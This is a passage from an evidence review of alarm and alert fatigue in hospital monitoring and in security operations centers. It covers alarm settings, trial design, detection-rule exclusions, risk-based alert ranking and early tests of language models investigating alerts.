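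An increase in alarms can be acceptable, because a patient may need a tighter limit than the default. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* describes an intensive care unit where new defaults cut the targeted alarms by 24 percent overall. But alarms for one type of extra heartbeat rose by 65 percent because staff had deliberately tightened that limit. Nurses' attitudes toward alarms did not improve.

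Resetting alarm limits around a patient's current readings can hide a slow decline. Suppose nurses set the heart rate limit to 15 percent above the current reading at the start of each shift. The patient's heart rate could rise from 100 to 114 on the first shift, to 130 on the second and to 149 on the third without setting off an alarm. A fixed outer limit, which nurses can't move without asking a doctor, would prevent this.

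Nurses also need to be able to use the monitor. Sowan, Staggers and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, asked 30 intensive care nurses to perform 40 common tasks. Only half could set the lower limit for cuff-measured mean blood pressure to 65, while 28 could switch off an arterial pressure alarm. A busy nurse may well switch an alarm off if that is easier than adjusting it.

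At many Israeli hospitals, only doctors may set alarm limits. Ron, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, studied what happened when one hospital trained nurses in two intensive care units and let them set the limits themselves. Observers recorded alarms in half-hour sessions before and after the change:

| | Adult unit, before | Adult unit, after | Children's unit, before | Children's unit, after |
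|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms per session | 23 | 11 | 13 | 20 |
| Monitor alarms that drew any response | 64% | 45% | 65% | 69% |

Ron and colleagues state in their abstract that the adult unit's response rate stayed at 50 percent, but their detailed results show a statistically significant drop. The adult unit had half as many alarms, yet its staff answered a smaller share of them, the opposite of what reducing alarm fatigue should do.

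The new limits may not have caused the drop. About 18 months passed between the two sets of observations, and the second set included only 78 monitor alarms from the adult unit. Nurses may also have been right to ignore more of the alarms. The researchers counted even a glance at the monitor as a response and did not report how staff responded to real emergencies, so their results don't show whether patients were safer.

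### Adding short delays

Many hospital alarms stop by themselves within seconds, so even a short delay before they sound can prevent them. Hospitals have studied delays most for oxygen saturation alarms. Oxygen saturation is the share of hemoglobin in the blood that is carrying oxygen, and it is usually above 95 percent in healthy people.

McGrath, Perreard and colleagues (2022) applied different alarm settings to more than 150,000 hours of recordings from general wards. Lowering the oxygen limit from 88 to 80 percent removed 88 percent of the alarms. Adding a 15-second delay removed 71 percent of the rest, leaving about 35 of every 1,000 original alarms.

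If the alarm limit is lowered to 80 percent, a patient's oxygen level can stay at 81 percent for hours without an alarm. A 15-second delay makes the alarm for a lasting drop 15 seconds late, which matters little on a ward where nurses typically take several minutes to arrive. It therefore makes sense to try a delay before lowering the limit. But a delay can hide repeated short drops. A patient whose oxygen falls below the limit for 14 seconds every minute would never set off the alarm, so staff should review the record for such patterns.

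McGrath and colleagues worked from recordings, so they could not observe how nurses would respond. Mammone provides better evidence that alarms decrease on a ward when the settings change. One unit lowered its oxygen alarm limit and lengthened the delay before the alarm sounds. Its oxygen alarm rate fell, while the comparison unit's rose. Mammone called the change safe, but two units are too few to rule out an increase in rare emergencies.

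*An Evidence-Based Approach to Reduce Nuisance Alarms and Alarm Fatigue* (Welch, 2011) reports that rapid response calls and transfers to intensive care fell dramatically at Dartmouth's hospital, where alarms sounded only after a patient's oxygen saturation had stayed below 80 percent for 15 seconds. Welch was a vice president at Masimo, which makes oxygen monitors. Dartmouth had also introduced continuous monitoring for these patients, so any benefit may have come from the monitoring itself rather than the quieter alarm settings.

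Some monitors can instead average the oxygen readings over a longer time. *Alarms, oxygen saturations, and SpO2 averaging time in the NICU* compared longer averaging with delaying the alarm, using data from ten newborns. Averaging over 16 seconds instead of 2 would have produced 53 percent fewer alarms, but each would have lasted 2.15 times as long, so the total time in alarm would have been almost the same (0.47 × 2.15 ≈ 1.01). Longer averaging also merges several short drops into one and makes them look less severe. Keeping the 2-second average and delaying the alarm by 15 seconds would have cut alarms by 67 percent without distorting the readings.

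### Removing duplicate alarms

One problem can set off several alarms. If a patient's blood pressure falls, for example, the monitor may sound separate alarms for the systolic pressure (the peak pressure during each heartbeat) and the mean pressure. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* also questions whether every patient needs oxygen alarms from both the left and right sides of the body.

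Duplicates can make an alarm harder to investigate. In the simulation by Sowan and colleagues, only 9 of 30 nurses could check which pressure had set off an alarm and switch the source if needed.

There is less evidence for removing duplicate alarms than for adding delays, because hospitals usually remove duplicates alongside other changes. Removing a duplicate is also risky, because the second alarm may be the only warning if the first sensor fails. Some apparent duplicates also carry information. In newborns with certain heart or lung problems, a difference in oxygen between the right hand and a foot is a warning sign. A ward should therefore decide which alarms are duplicates separately for each group of patients.

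### Monitoring fewer patients

Hospitals often keep patients on telemetry, which sends their heart rhythm to a central screen, after they no longer need it. *Indication‐specific event rates among hospitalized patients undergoing continuous cardiac monitoring* cites a study of low-risk patients with chest pain whose monitors averaged 4.7 alarms an hour. Monitoring changed their care in only 0.2 percent of cases.

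Someone has to remember to stop the monitoring, and a computer system can prompt them. *A Multimodal Quality Improvement Initiative to Reduce Non-ICU Telemetry Overutilization* (Al Janabi, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital where telemetry orders now expire at noon on the patient's second day, and doctors who want to continue have to order it again. The hospital also taught its junior doctors the American Heart Association's criteria for monitoring and made it easier to see in the medical record who was on telemetry.

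Taking a patient off a monitor stops the useful alarms as well as the useless ones, so hospitals that do this should count cardiac arrests among the patients they no longer monitor. *Association Between Off-site Central Monitoring Using Standardized Cardiac Telemetry and Clinical Outcomes* (Cantillon et al., 2016) reports a similar check at the Cleveland Clinic. After the hospital adopted standard criteria, the number of patients on telemetry outside intensive care fell from about 670 to 580 a week. There were 126 cardiac or respiratory arrests before the change and 122 after it. This is reassuring, although the study compared two periods rather than similar wards.

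### Sending alarms to the right nurse

When an alarm sounds in a corridor, each person who hears it may assume that someone else is responding, as the nurse in Worcester did. Sending the alarm to the responsible nurse's phone makes clear who should respond. AHRQ, the U.S. agency behind the patient safety site PSNet, recommends that each unit decide which alarms to send to a pager or phone, based on its patients and how its staff work.

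When an alarm is sent to a nurse's phone, the nurse may be unable to leave another patient, or the phone may have lost its connection. The system needs to pass an unanswered alarm to a second nurse after a set time. Phones will add to the noise unless the ward also turns down some bedside alarms.

The alternative is to have technicians in another room watch the monitors and call the ward when something looks serious. Cleveland Clinic says it set up such a unit partly because earlier studies had found that up to 44 percent of cardiac arrests in hospital were not detected appropriately.

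Cantillon and colleagues looked at 979 emergency team calls that came within an hour of a change in the patient's heart rate or rhythm. The central unit had detected the change and correctly notified the ward in 79 percent of these cases. Nurses who rely on the unit may watch the screens less themselves, so the hospital needs to know about the failures in the other 21 percent.

### New alarm sounds

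Alarm sounds are probably the hardest thing for a single ward to change, because new sounds usually require new equipment or software. The medical alarm standard, IEC 60601-1-8, used to recommend a different short melody for each type of problem, such as heart or breathing problems. Clinicians found these melodies hard to learn and tell apart. A 2020 amendment added auditory icons, which are sounds that resemble what they stand for, such as a heartbeat for a heart problem or rattling pills for a drug delivery problem.

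*Auditory Icon Alarms Are More Accurately and Quickly Identified than Current Standard Melodic Alarms* (McNeer and colleagues, 2018) tested both types of sound with 20 anesthesia staff in a simulated intensive care unit. Staff who heard the icons identified 88 percent of alarms correctly and took about 12 seconds, compared with 43 percent and about 15 seconds for those who heard the melodies.

Icons may help a nurse decide which alarm to answer first, but they don't make false alarms less common. A nurse who has learned to expect false heart alarms will just recognize them faster. A hospital that has both old and new equipment also risks confusion, since the same problem could make different sounds in neighboring rooms.

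### Combining several changes

*Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen and colleagues, 2014) describes the best-known hospital project, which took place on a cardiac ward at Boston Medical Center. Life-threatening heart rhythms there had set off only "warning" alarms. *How to Combat Alarm Fatigue* (Linson, 2014) reports that staff raised these to "crisis" alarms, which require immediate action, and that nurses adjusted the settings for each patient. The ward also widened the default heart rate limits and added an audible alarm for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat.

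The ward's audible alarms fell by 89 percent, from 87,823 a week to about 10,000, with no harmful events attributed to the changes, according to *Boston Medical Center Reduces Cardiac Unit Alarms by 89%* in Becker's Hospital Review. ECRI reports that the hospital then extended the program to nine other units.

The most useful idea from the Boston ward was to make some alarms more urgent while removing others. But this could backfire if many of the crisis alarms were false, because staff would learn to discount the ward's most important sound.

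James Piepenbrink, who directed clinical engineering at the hospital, said that staff responded more to the remaining alarms and "were keenly listening" for them (PatientCareLink, *Boston Medical Center Tackles Alarm Fatigue and Noise*). That is plausible, but it is the impression of someone involved in the project. The pilot also lasted only six weeks, which is too short to show whether rare deaths had become more or less common.

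Lewis and Oster introduced another well-known package, the CEASE bundle, in 2019. The letters stand for communication about alarms, daily electrode changes, appropriateness of monitoring, setup of alarm limits for each patient, and education. They reported 31 percent fewer alarms after a unit adopted the bundle.

Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues (2026), in *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, tested an addition to CEASE by putting a laminated checklist under every monitor in one Istanbul intensive care unit for 15 days. They compared the unit's 62 nurses with 53 from three other units. With the checklist, average response times fell from 43 to 35 seconds for low-priority alarms, 36 to 30 for medium-priority ones, and 13 to 10 for high-priority ones. Nurses also reported less alarm fatigue.

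However, some of the comparison group's figures are hard to believe. Its response time to medium-priority alarms had the same average (56.5 seconds) and standard deviation (24.6 seconds) before and after. The average number of repeated alarms was also identical to two decimal places. Two separate days of observation would almost never produce such exact matches. The comparison units also had no high-priority alarms, so there was no comparison for the fastest responses. Even if the figures are right, 15 days is too short to show whether nurses would still notice a laminated card after six months.

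Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, reviewed 13 publications and found no proof that bundles of changes work better than single changes. It was also uncertain whether the benefits lasted. A ward that wants to learn which parts of a bundle are worth the effort should therefore introduce them one at a time.

### Why fewer alarms may not mean safer patients

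Most hospital projects compare the number of alarms on one ward before and after a change, but that number can fall for reasons unrelated to the project. The San Francisco patient's monitor sounded 211 times an hour, or about 5,000 times a day. A ward that started a project during that patient's stay would have seen a large drop in alarms when the patient left, whatever the staff had done. Wards are also likely to start projects when alarms are unusually frequent, and such periods tend to end on their own.

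Even a real reduction in alarms benefits patients only if the ward removed the right alarms or staff respond better to the rest, since turning off every monitor would also reduce alarms. Ferreira and colleagues found that researchers rarely measured patient outcomes, and they cite a meta-analysis in which alarm management had only a small overall effect even on the number of alarms.

Two large randomized trials of computer alerts in medical records measured what happened to patients. The trials did not test bedside monitor alarms, but they show why hospitals need to measure outcomes directly.

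Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, studied 6,030 patients at six American hospitals. Software used blood tests to detect a sudden loss of kidney function. For a randomly chosen half of the patients, it then alerted clinicians who opened the patient's record. Within 14 days, 21.3 percent of patients in the alert group had worse kidney injury, needed dialysis or died, compared with 20.9 percent in the other group.

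At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6 percent of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6 percent of the other patients. These hospitals had only 13 percent of the study's patients, so the difference may be due to chance, and the researchers couldn't explain it. Still, the result is serious enough that nobody should assume an accurate alert is harmless.

One likely reason the alert didn't help patients is that no single treatment reverses acute kidney injury, so it didn't lead to one clear action. A process plant's review team might have rejected such an alert for that reason. Fewer alerts would have spared doctors some interruptions, but getting doctors to respond to more of them might not have helped patients.

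The SCREEN trial, reported in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi and colleagues, 2024), had the opposite result. It tested an alert for possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 45 wards in Saudi Arabia. The alert was based on fast breathing, low blood pressure and reduced consciousness. Wards started using it in random order, and about 60,000 patients took part. Before a ward started using the alert, the software ran silently, so the researchers knew which patients would have set it off.

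After adjustment for other differences, patients on wards with the alert were 15 percent less likely to die in the hospital within 90 days. Doctors were also more likely to order fluids and test for lactate, a sign of poor circulation, within 12 hours of an alert. However, kidney dialysis, one type of bowel infection and emergency calls for cardiac arrest increased, so the alert may have caused some harm.

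A hospital can't tell from the number of alerts whether they help patients. The sepsis alert went off for 14.6 percent of patients on wards that used it. This added thousands of alerts, so a hospital that judged the project by their number would have called it a failure. In the kidney trial, a hospital could have cut alerts to zero without making patients measurably worse off.

### An evaluation that could show a benefit

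A hospital can test new alarm settings using the design of the SCREEN trial. Several wards start with their old settings and switch to the new ones in random order, a few weeks apart. The wards that have not yet switched act as the comparison. This separates the effect of the new settings from changes that affect the whole hospital, such as a winter flu season or a shortage of nurses.

The main measure should be how quickly staff respond to true alarms. Reviewers who don't know which settings were in use can check video or recorded waveforms to confirm which alarms were true. This takes a lot of recording because true alarms that need action are rare. In the larger Philadelphia video study, there were 50 in 551 hours, or about one every 11 hours. Suppose nurses reach 60 percent of these patients within three minutes and the hospital hopes to raise this to 80 percent. To detect that improvement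 reliably, the hospital would need about 80 such alarms under each setting, or nearly 1,800 hours of video in total. It would need more if the results differed a lot between wards.

A quicker method is to plant an event. A trainer can connect a device that imitates a patient's heartbeat to a monitor in an unused room, make it show a dangerous rhythm, and time how long it takes someone to come. The room has to look occupied, or nurses will know that nothing is wrong. Staff should know in general that tests take place, and the trainer must be able to cancel a test immediately if a real emergency occurs. Tests should also be rare, because every planted alarm is false and could teach nurses to discount real ones.

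The hospital also has to find out what the silenced alarms would have caught. If the monitors store their readings, a computer can apply the old settings to the same data and list every alarm that staff no longer heard. Reviewers need to check a large sample of these. If they examine 300 of 10,000 silenced alarms and find none that needed action, as many as 1 percent of the total, or 100 alarms, could still have needed it. They would have to check 3,000 and find none to lower that limit to about 0.1 percent.

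Reviewers can save time by starting with the patients who got worse. For every cardiac arrest, emergency team call and unplanned transfer to intensive care, they can compare when the alarm would have sounded under the old and new settings. If the new settings delay the alarm by 15 seconds, the change probably made no difference, but if they delay it by two hours, the ward may have silenced an alarm that it needs.

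The hospital can then weigh the two effects against each other. Suppose 40 emergencies would set off an alarm under the old settings and nurses respond to 60 percent of them in time, or 24. The new settings miss 4 of the 40 and leave 36:

| Settings | Emergencies that set off an alarm | Answered in time | Patients reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 40 | 60% | 24 |
| New, large improvement in response | 36 | 80% | About 29 |
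| New, small improvement in response | 36 | 63% | About 23 |

The new settings are better only if nurses answer more than two-thirds of the remaining true alarms in time. If nurses don't respond any better than before, the ward is quieter but two or three fewer patients get help in time. The hospital should decide before the test how large an improvement it needs, and switch a ward back to the old settings if reviewers find that the new ones have hidden a serious emergency.

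Deaths and cardiac arrests are too rare to compare at a single hospital, so hospitals that make the same change could also combine their counts.

### What the Joint Commission requires

American hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission have to manage their alarms but don't have to run an evaluation like this. The Commission's first alarm goal, in 2003 and 2004, covered maintenance, testing, settings and whether staff could hear the alarms. The Commission retired the goal in 2005 because it thought the problem had received enough attention, according to its *Alarm system safety* (2013).

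In a survey in 2012, 70 percent of respondents believed that their alarms were managed effectively, but fewer than half had a process for the whole organization. After the deaths that it described in its 2013 alert, the Commission introduced a new goal, NPSG.06.01.01, in stages:

| Deadline | What hospitals had to do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | Leaders make alarm safety a priority | Deleted |
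| During 2014 | Identify the most important alarms to manage | Kept |
| January 2016 | Set policies for those alarms, including who may change limits or turn alarms off | Kept |
| January 2016 | Educate staff about the alarms they are responsible for | Not in the new goal |

The Joint Commission replaced all of its National Patient Safety Goals, including NPSG.06.01.01, in January 2026. Its *National Performance Goals* (2025) keeps the main requirements of NPSG.06.01.01 almost word for word as NPG.01.05.01. The Commission lists the leadership requirement as deleted. The requirement to educate staff is not on its list of deletions, so the Commission may have dropped it earlier.

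When hospitals choose which alarms to manage, they still have to consider the risk to patients if nobody responds, their own past incidents, and whether an alarm adds unnecessarily to noise and alarm fatigue. Their policies must also cover how staff monitor and respond to alarms. But the goal sets no target for response times or missed emergencies, so a hospital can meet it with good written policies and still not know whether its patients are safer.

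## Sorting alerts in a security operations center

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organization's computers for break-ins. Unlike hospital patients, the attackers it looks for try not to set off alarms. A SOC also gets far more alerts than a hospital ward or a control room, and hardly any of them come from a successful attack.

### How an alert reaches an analyst

Computers keep logs of events such as programs starting and users logging in. A detection rule is a pattern that software compares with each new log record. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, describe a public rule that raises an alert when the Windows program certutil runs with the instruction "encode", because attackers can use it to disguise files before stealing them. Administrators also encode files for ordinary reasons, and the rule's notes warn that this will cause some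 false alerts.

A central system collects alerts from many tools, combines related ones and puts them in a queue. An analyst opens an alert, looks up other records about the computer or the user, and either closes the alert or passes it to a more senior colleague.

To sort alerts well, analysts need to know the organization as well as the technology. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs for *99% False Positives* (2022). One described a surge of strange network traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool nobody had told the SOC about. Many SOCs work for outside customers, and some interviewees said their analysts pass on doubtful alerts because they fear fines or looking incompetent. Like the weather agency and the shopkeeper, the SOC and its customer stand to lose different things, so the customer gets more warnings than it wants.

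Attackers make all this harder because, unlike a pump, they can adapt to the alarms. They can read public detection rules and work around them, set off alerts in one place to distract from another, or leave long gaps between steps so that each alert looks isolated. A SOC therefore can't assume that a rule that caught last year's attacks will catch this year's, even if its own network hasn't changed.

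### How many alerts there are, and what causes them

People in the field often say that 99 percent of alerts are false. That figure appears in the title of a study by Alahmadi and colleagues and comes from one analyst's remark. In a separate survey of 20 practitioners, one reported a single real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, while another reported 50 legitimate alerts in every 200.

Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the "99 percent" were benign triggers, meaning correct alerts about activity that the organization has a good reason to allow. For example, a rule may detect an outdated version of Java that a company keeps because an old system needs it. False alerts also occur. One customer sold a folding table called a "drop table", and every sale set off a false alert because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data.

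Neither kind of alert needs a response, but they need different fixes. The table seller needs a better rule, because the current one mistakes a product name for a command. The company with the old Java needs to update it or tell the SOC which computers to ignore, because a more accurate detector would still raise the same alert.

Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), analyzed 115.6 million alerts from one network monitoring tool at the SOC of a supercomputing center in Illinois. The tool produced an average of about 134,000 alerts a day from April 2018 to August 2020 and about 25,000 a day from December 2020 to July 2022. In the later period, the SOC automatically blocked the source of many alerts, but the drop doesn't show how much this helped, because the earlier period included a wave of scanning by a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

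Automatic blocking dealt with 45 percent of the later alerts and left about 13,800 a day for a team of nine. If all nine had worked eight hours a day, every day of the year, they would have had 19 seconds for each alert. These figures exclude alerts from the SOC's other tools, which the researchers couldn't count.

The researchers sorted the later alerts by cause. The last column, calculated from their figures, leaves out the alerts that the system handled by itself:

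| Cause | Alerts | Share of all alerts | Share of alerts left for analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Failed attack, blocked automatically | 3.9 million | 27% | None |
| Benign trigger | 7.1 million | 49% | 57% |
| Unknown | 3.4 million | 24% | 43% |

The 1,114 true alerts behind the 0.01 percent figure came from just three attacks, and one attack produced 1,101 of them. Without that attack, the share would have been about one in a million. The share of true alerts therefore depends on how many alerts each attack triggers as well as on how good the rules are. The unknown alerts could also include attacks that nobody discovered.

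Three causes account for more than 90 percent of the benign triggers: security tests by outside firms working with the SOC, the monitoring tool's failures to write its own logs, and partners' websites that the center hosted on its own network. A review like the ones at process plants could have moved the logging failures out of the analysts' queue, since those failures need repair, not investigation. But the researchers and two SOC analysts had to do a lot of manual work to find the harmless causes, because many were undocumented. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was a test scanner that a member of the SOC had set up.

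One of the three attacks shows that even an alert that stands out can wait hours for a response. At 3:42 a.m. on November 10, 2021, an attacker entered a server through a database account that had no password. The break-in set off no alert, but two minutes later the server began setting off alerts by scanning other computers. It produced 1,100 alerts in about three and a half hours, while the average computer there produced 0.14 in four hours. An analyst blocked the server at 7:11 a.m.

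Both the size of the queue and the time of day may have delayed the response. This SOC discovered most attacks during working hours, especially between 8 and 10 a.m., although more of them began outside working hours. Hiring someone for the night shift might have helped as much as removing useless alerts.

Having fewer alerts would not have helped the SOC detect some attacks. Of 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, four set off no relevant alert from the monitoring tool. The SOC learned of them from users, a mailing list and other sources. In one of the four, an intruder used the center's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The SOC then wrote a detection rule that later caught someone else doing the same thing.

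Surveys cover more organizations but measure less. SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026) drew on responses from 444 people who work in security operations and 69 executives. SANS is a security training company, and sponsors supported the survey. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS*, practitioners chose staffing as their main challenge more often than any other, although only 14 percent did so.

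Another SANS paper, *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), cites the 2025 survey as finding that two-thirds of teams can't keep up and that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. It also calculates that 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts if each alert got ten minutes. The arithmetic is right (4,500 × 10 minutes is 750 hours, or about 94 eight-hour days), but it assumes that a person examines every alert separately. At the supercomputing center, nobody needed to spend ten minutes on a password-guessing attempt that the system had already blocked. TandemTrace sponsored the paper, which argues for using AI in SOCs.

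### Two breaches with unanswered alerts

In late 2013, attackers stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the American retail chain Target. Target had installed a $1.6 million malware detection system months earlier. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, the system detected the malware, and a security operations center in Bangalore passed the alert to another in Minneapolis, which took no action. The system could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that feature off.

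*A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach*, a 2014 report by the staff of the U.S. Senate's commerce committee, relied mainly on press accounts and expert analyses. It treated the alerts as one of several missed chances to stop the theft. The attackers had entered with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor, and Target's network let them move from there to the payment systems.

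Overload is a plausible explanation for Target's inaction, but the case for it is weak without figures for how many other alerts the Minneapolis team had that day. Someone in Bangalore noticed the alert and passed it on, so it wasn't lost in the first queue. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the security team may have been skeptical of the alert. If so, the problem was that the team had learned to discount alerts, and a larger team might have ignored this one too.

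On May 14, 2021, criminals encrypted computers across Ireland's public health service, forcing hospitals to cancel appointments and work on paper. The *Independent Post Incident Review* (2021), which the service commissioned from the consulting firm PwC, traced the attack to an employee who had opened a malicious spreadsheet on March 18. On March 31, antivirus software on that computer detected two programs that attackers commonly use, but it was set to report them, not block them. On May 13, the day before the encryption, the service's security supplier emailed about unhandled threats on at least 16 systems. The security team asked colleagues to restart the servers.

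The unanswered alerts can be explained without alarm fatigue. The health service had about 15 people in cybersecurity jobs for more than 70,000 computers and other devices, and no team able to monitor and investigate alerts across its network. Sorting the alerts better wouldn't have helped much, because there was hardly anyone to work through them. PwC also found that one hospital and Ireland's Department of Health acted on signs of the same attackers and largely prevented the encryption of their own systems, so the warnings were good enough to use.

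### Narrowing the rules

The usual response to a noisy rule is to add an exclusion, a condition under which the rule does not raise an alert. For example, a rule meant to detect attackers deleting important scheduled tasks also raised alerts when Windows removed and re-created some of its antivirus program's tasks during upgrades. The rule's maintainers excluded changes made by the computer's own account.

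To study what happens to exclusions after they are added, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined 8,234 revisions over nine years to rules in SigmaHQ, a public collection that many organizations use. Revisions added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended up with more than they started with and 37 with fewer. An estimated 86.7 percent of exclusions were still in force after three years.

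The study's explanation is that people review a rule when it raises an alert, and an exclusion prevents the alerts that would lead someone to reconsider it. This fits the timing, since about half of the removals happened within six months and very few after two years. But an exclusion should last as long as the harmless activity does, so a company that still uses the same backup program after three years still needs the exclusion. The study looked only at the text of the rules, so it can't show how many exclusions had become unnecessary.

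Dhananjeyan and Kumaran also found that exclusions lasted about as long on rules that were the only ones covering a type of attack as on rules with backups. They concluded that nobody was prioritizing the riskier exclusions for review. They may be right, but only 71 exclusions were on rules without a backup, and eight of those exclusions had been removed, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

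Their most useful finding is that an attacker with ordinary access could exploit 64 percent of the exclusions based on file names or locations. For example, if a rule ignores any program called chrome.exe, an attacker can give a malicious program that name, but if it ignores only the chrome.exe in a protected system folder, the attacker first needs administrator rights to put a file there. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran didn't look for attacks that had used these exclusions, but they cite an earlier experiment in which researchers found ways around nearly half of a set of widely used rules.

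A SOC can start by reviewing exclusions that are both broad and open to anyone, which made up 12 percent of the file-based exclusions. It can leave alone another 18 percent, which each named a specific file in a protected location. The fix can be simple. In one revision, a maintainer replaced five bare program names with three full file paths.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran also suggest giving each exclusion an expiry or review date. A review date is probably better, because automatic expiry could bring back hundreds of alerts overnight. On that date, someone could run the rule on the past month's logs without the exclusion. If the harmless program no longer appears, they can remove the exclusion.

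A rule that doesn't need exclusions is better still. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) examines how to write more specific rules. It also relays a criticism of machine learning tools that sort alerts afterwards as "end of pipe" solutions, since they leave the source of the noise in place. But very specific rules are easier for attackers to avoid. Analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues that rule writers often keep rules broad on purpose because malware changes so quickly.

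Grouping alerts shortens the queue without hiding any event completely, but it can lose details. At the supercomputing center, the monitoring tool combined an attacker's scans of many computers into one alert and left out the list of computers. Yang and colleagues had to recover the list from connection logs, which the SOC kept for only two years. A grouped alert should keep a link to everything it replaces.

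### Ranking the queue

A security operations center can put the most suspicious alerts first instead of hiding some. A popular method, risk-based alerting, scores each alert partly by what else has happened on the same computer. A crashed document reader, a new user account and a large upload may each be harmless, but all three on one computer in a day could mean that someone has broken in and is stealing data.

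Companies have reported good results with the method, including a rise in the share of true alerts from 7 to 33 percent at one company. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) reported the first systematic test in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* They scored the alerts in eight datasets on five features: the severity level assigned by the rule's author, how many alerts the same computer produced within a short time, how many different rules it set off, how rare the type of alert was, and how irregular its timing was.

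They measured each ranking by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one. Suppose a queue has one true alert and four false ones. If the true alert ranks second, it is above three of the four false ones, so the AUROC is 0.75. A random order gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect order gives 1.

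Severity alone had a mean AUROC of 0.72. Counting the different rules that a computer set off within about an hour was the best single method, at 0.87. A weighted combination of all five features reached 0.92. To keep the test fair, the researchers set each dataset's weights using only the other seven.

AUROC says little about an analyst's day, because it doesn't depend on how rare true alerts are. Uetz and colleagues therefore also counted how many true alerts an analyst would find by reviewing only the top tenth of the queue, in the two datasets where true alerts were rarest:

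| Dataset | Alerts reviewed | True alerts found, combined ranking | True alerts found, severity ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,186 alerts, 44 true | About 919 | 43 | 28.6 on average |
| 1,819 alerts, 51 true | About 182 | 50 | 7.7 on average |

This is a large improvement, but in the first dataset the analyst would still review about 20 false alerts for each true one. The ratio would be far worse at the supercomputing center, where a tenth of the queue was nearly 1,400 alerts a day and an average of two a day came from successful attacks. Even with a perfect ranking, no more than about one in 700 of the alerts reviewed would be true.

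The 0.92 also depends on hindsight, because the ranking used alerts from both before and after the one being scored. A SOC would have to wait at least half an hour before using it. When Uetz and colleagues allowed only earlier alerts, the mean fell to 0.75, barely better than sorting by severity. They call this drop manageable, but it removes most of the benefit for a SOC that has to react within minutes. A reasonable compromise is to sort new alerts by severity and rank them again an hour later.

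The datasets were also easier than real life in some ways. Only one included the activity of a real company, and its attack was simulated. In two others, more than 80 percent of alerts were true, which no SOC would expect. The method also favors attacks that set off many alerts. One of the three attacks at the supercomputing center did, but another set off a single alert, which a ranking based on bursts could easily put near the bottom.

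Rarity might help with such an attack. Yang and colleagues found that all three attacks involved unusually rare alerts, or unusual combinations of them, on the affected computer. In the test by Uetz and colleagues, rarity alone did no better than chance. The two studies measured rarity differently. Yang and colleagues added up the rarity of every type of alert on a computer that day, so a greater variety of alerts also raised the score. Three attacks are too few to show that rarity helps, but they are a reason to keep it in the score.

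Uetz and colleagues didn't test whether analysts would trust the ranking or feel less fatigued. An analyst who doesn't trust it may keep checking the bottom of the queue, just as the students with an unreliable alarm seem to have kept checking the gauge.

### Having AI investigate alerts

People still have to investigate alerts after they are ranked. Language models can do some of this work by searching the logs, summarizing what they find and deciding whether an alert points to malicious activity. In the 2026 SANS survey, 79 percent of SOCs used AI or machine learning tools, but only 36 percent had made them part of a defined workflow.

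Independent evidence from working SOCs is scarce. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 87 main studies and found that only a few had tested their methods in real operations. Most relied on public datasets or simulations.

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, tested a step-by-step procedure for investigating alerts with a language model. They gave the model an alert whose only text was "Suspicious behaviour", along with a summary of the network logs. The model chose from a set of prepared searches and could also write its own. A second step summarized the results, and a third judged the alert malicious, benign or uncertain, or asked for one more round of searching. The model's verdicts were significantly more accurate with this procedure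 than without it.

The result shows that a model, like an analyst, does better when it can look things up. It doesn't show how well AI would do in a SOC, because the researchers used only one invented alert and two half-hour sets of logs, one from an attack and one from a quiet period. Repeating the test many times shows how consistent a model is, but not how it would handle other attacks. The researchers also chose four small, cheap models, which are far weaker than the best available in late 2026.

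An AI system can look at every alert, which nine people can't, and cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. A hundred investigations cost less than $10 with the models the researchers paid to use, so investigating all 13,800 daily alerts at the supercomputing center would have cost less than $1,400 a day.

An AI system that sorts alerts needs a human baseline. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested 12 SOC employees on real alarms from their own SOC. The employees judged 83 percent of the alarms correctly but rarely gave a correct reason. Asking an AI system to justify every verdict would therefore hold it to a higher standard than the people it assists. That may still be worthwhile, because a reason gives the analyst something to check.

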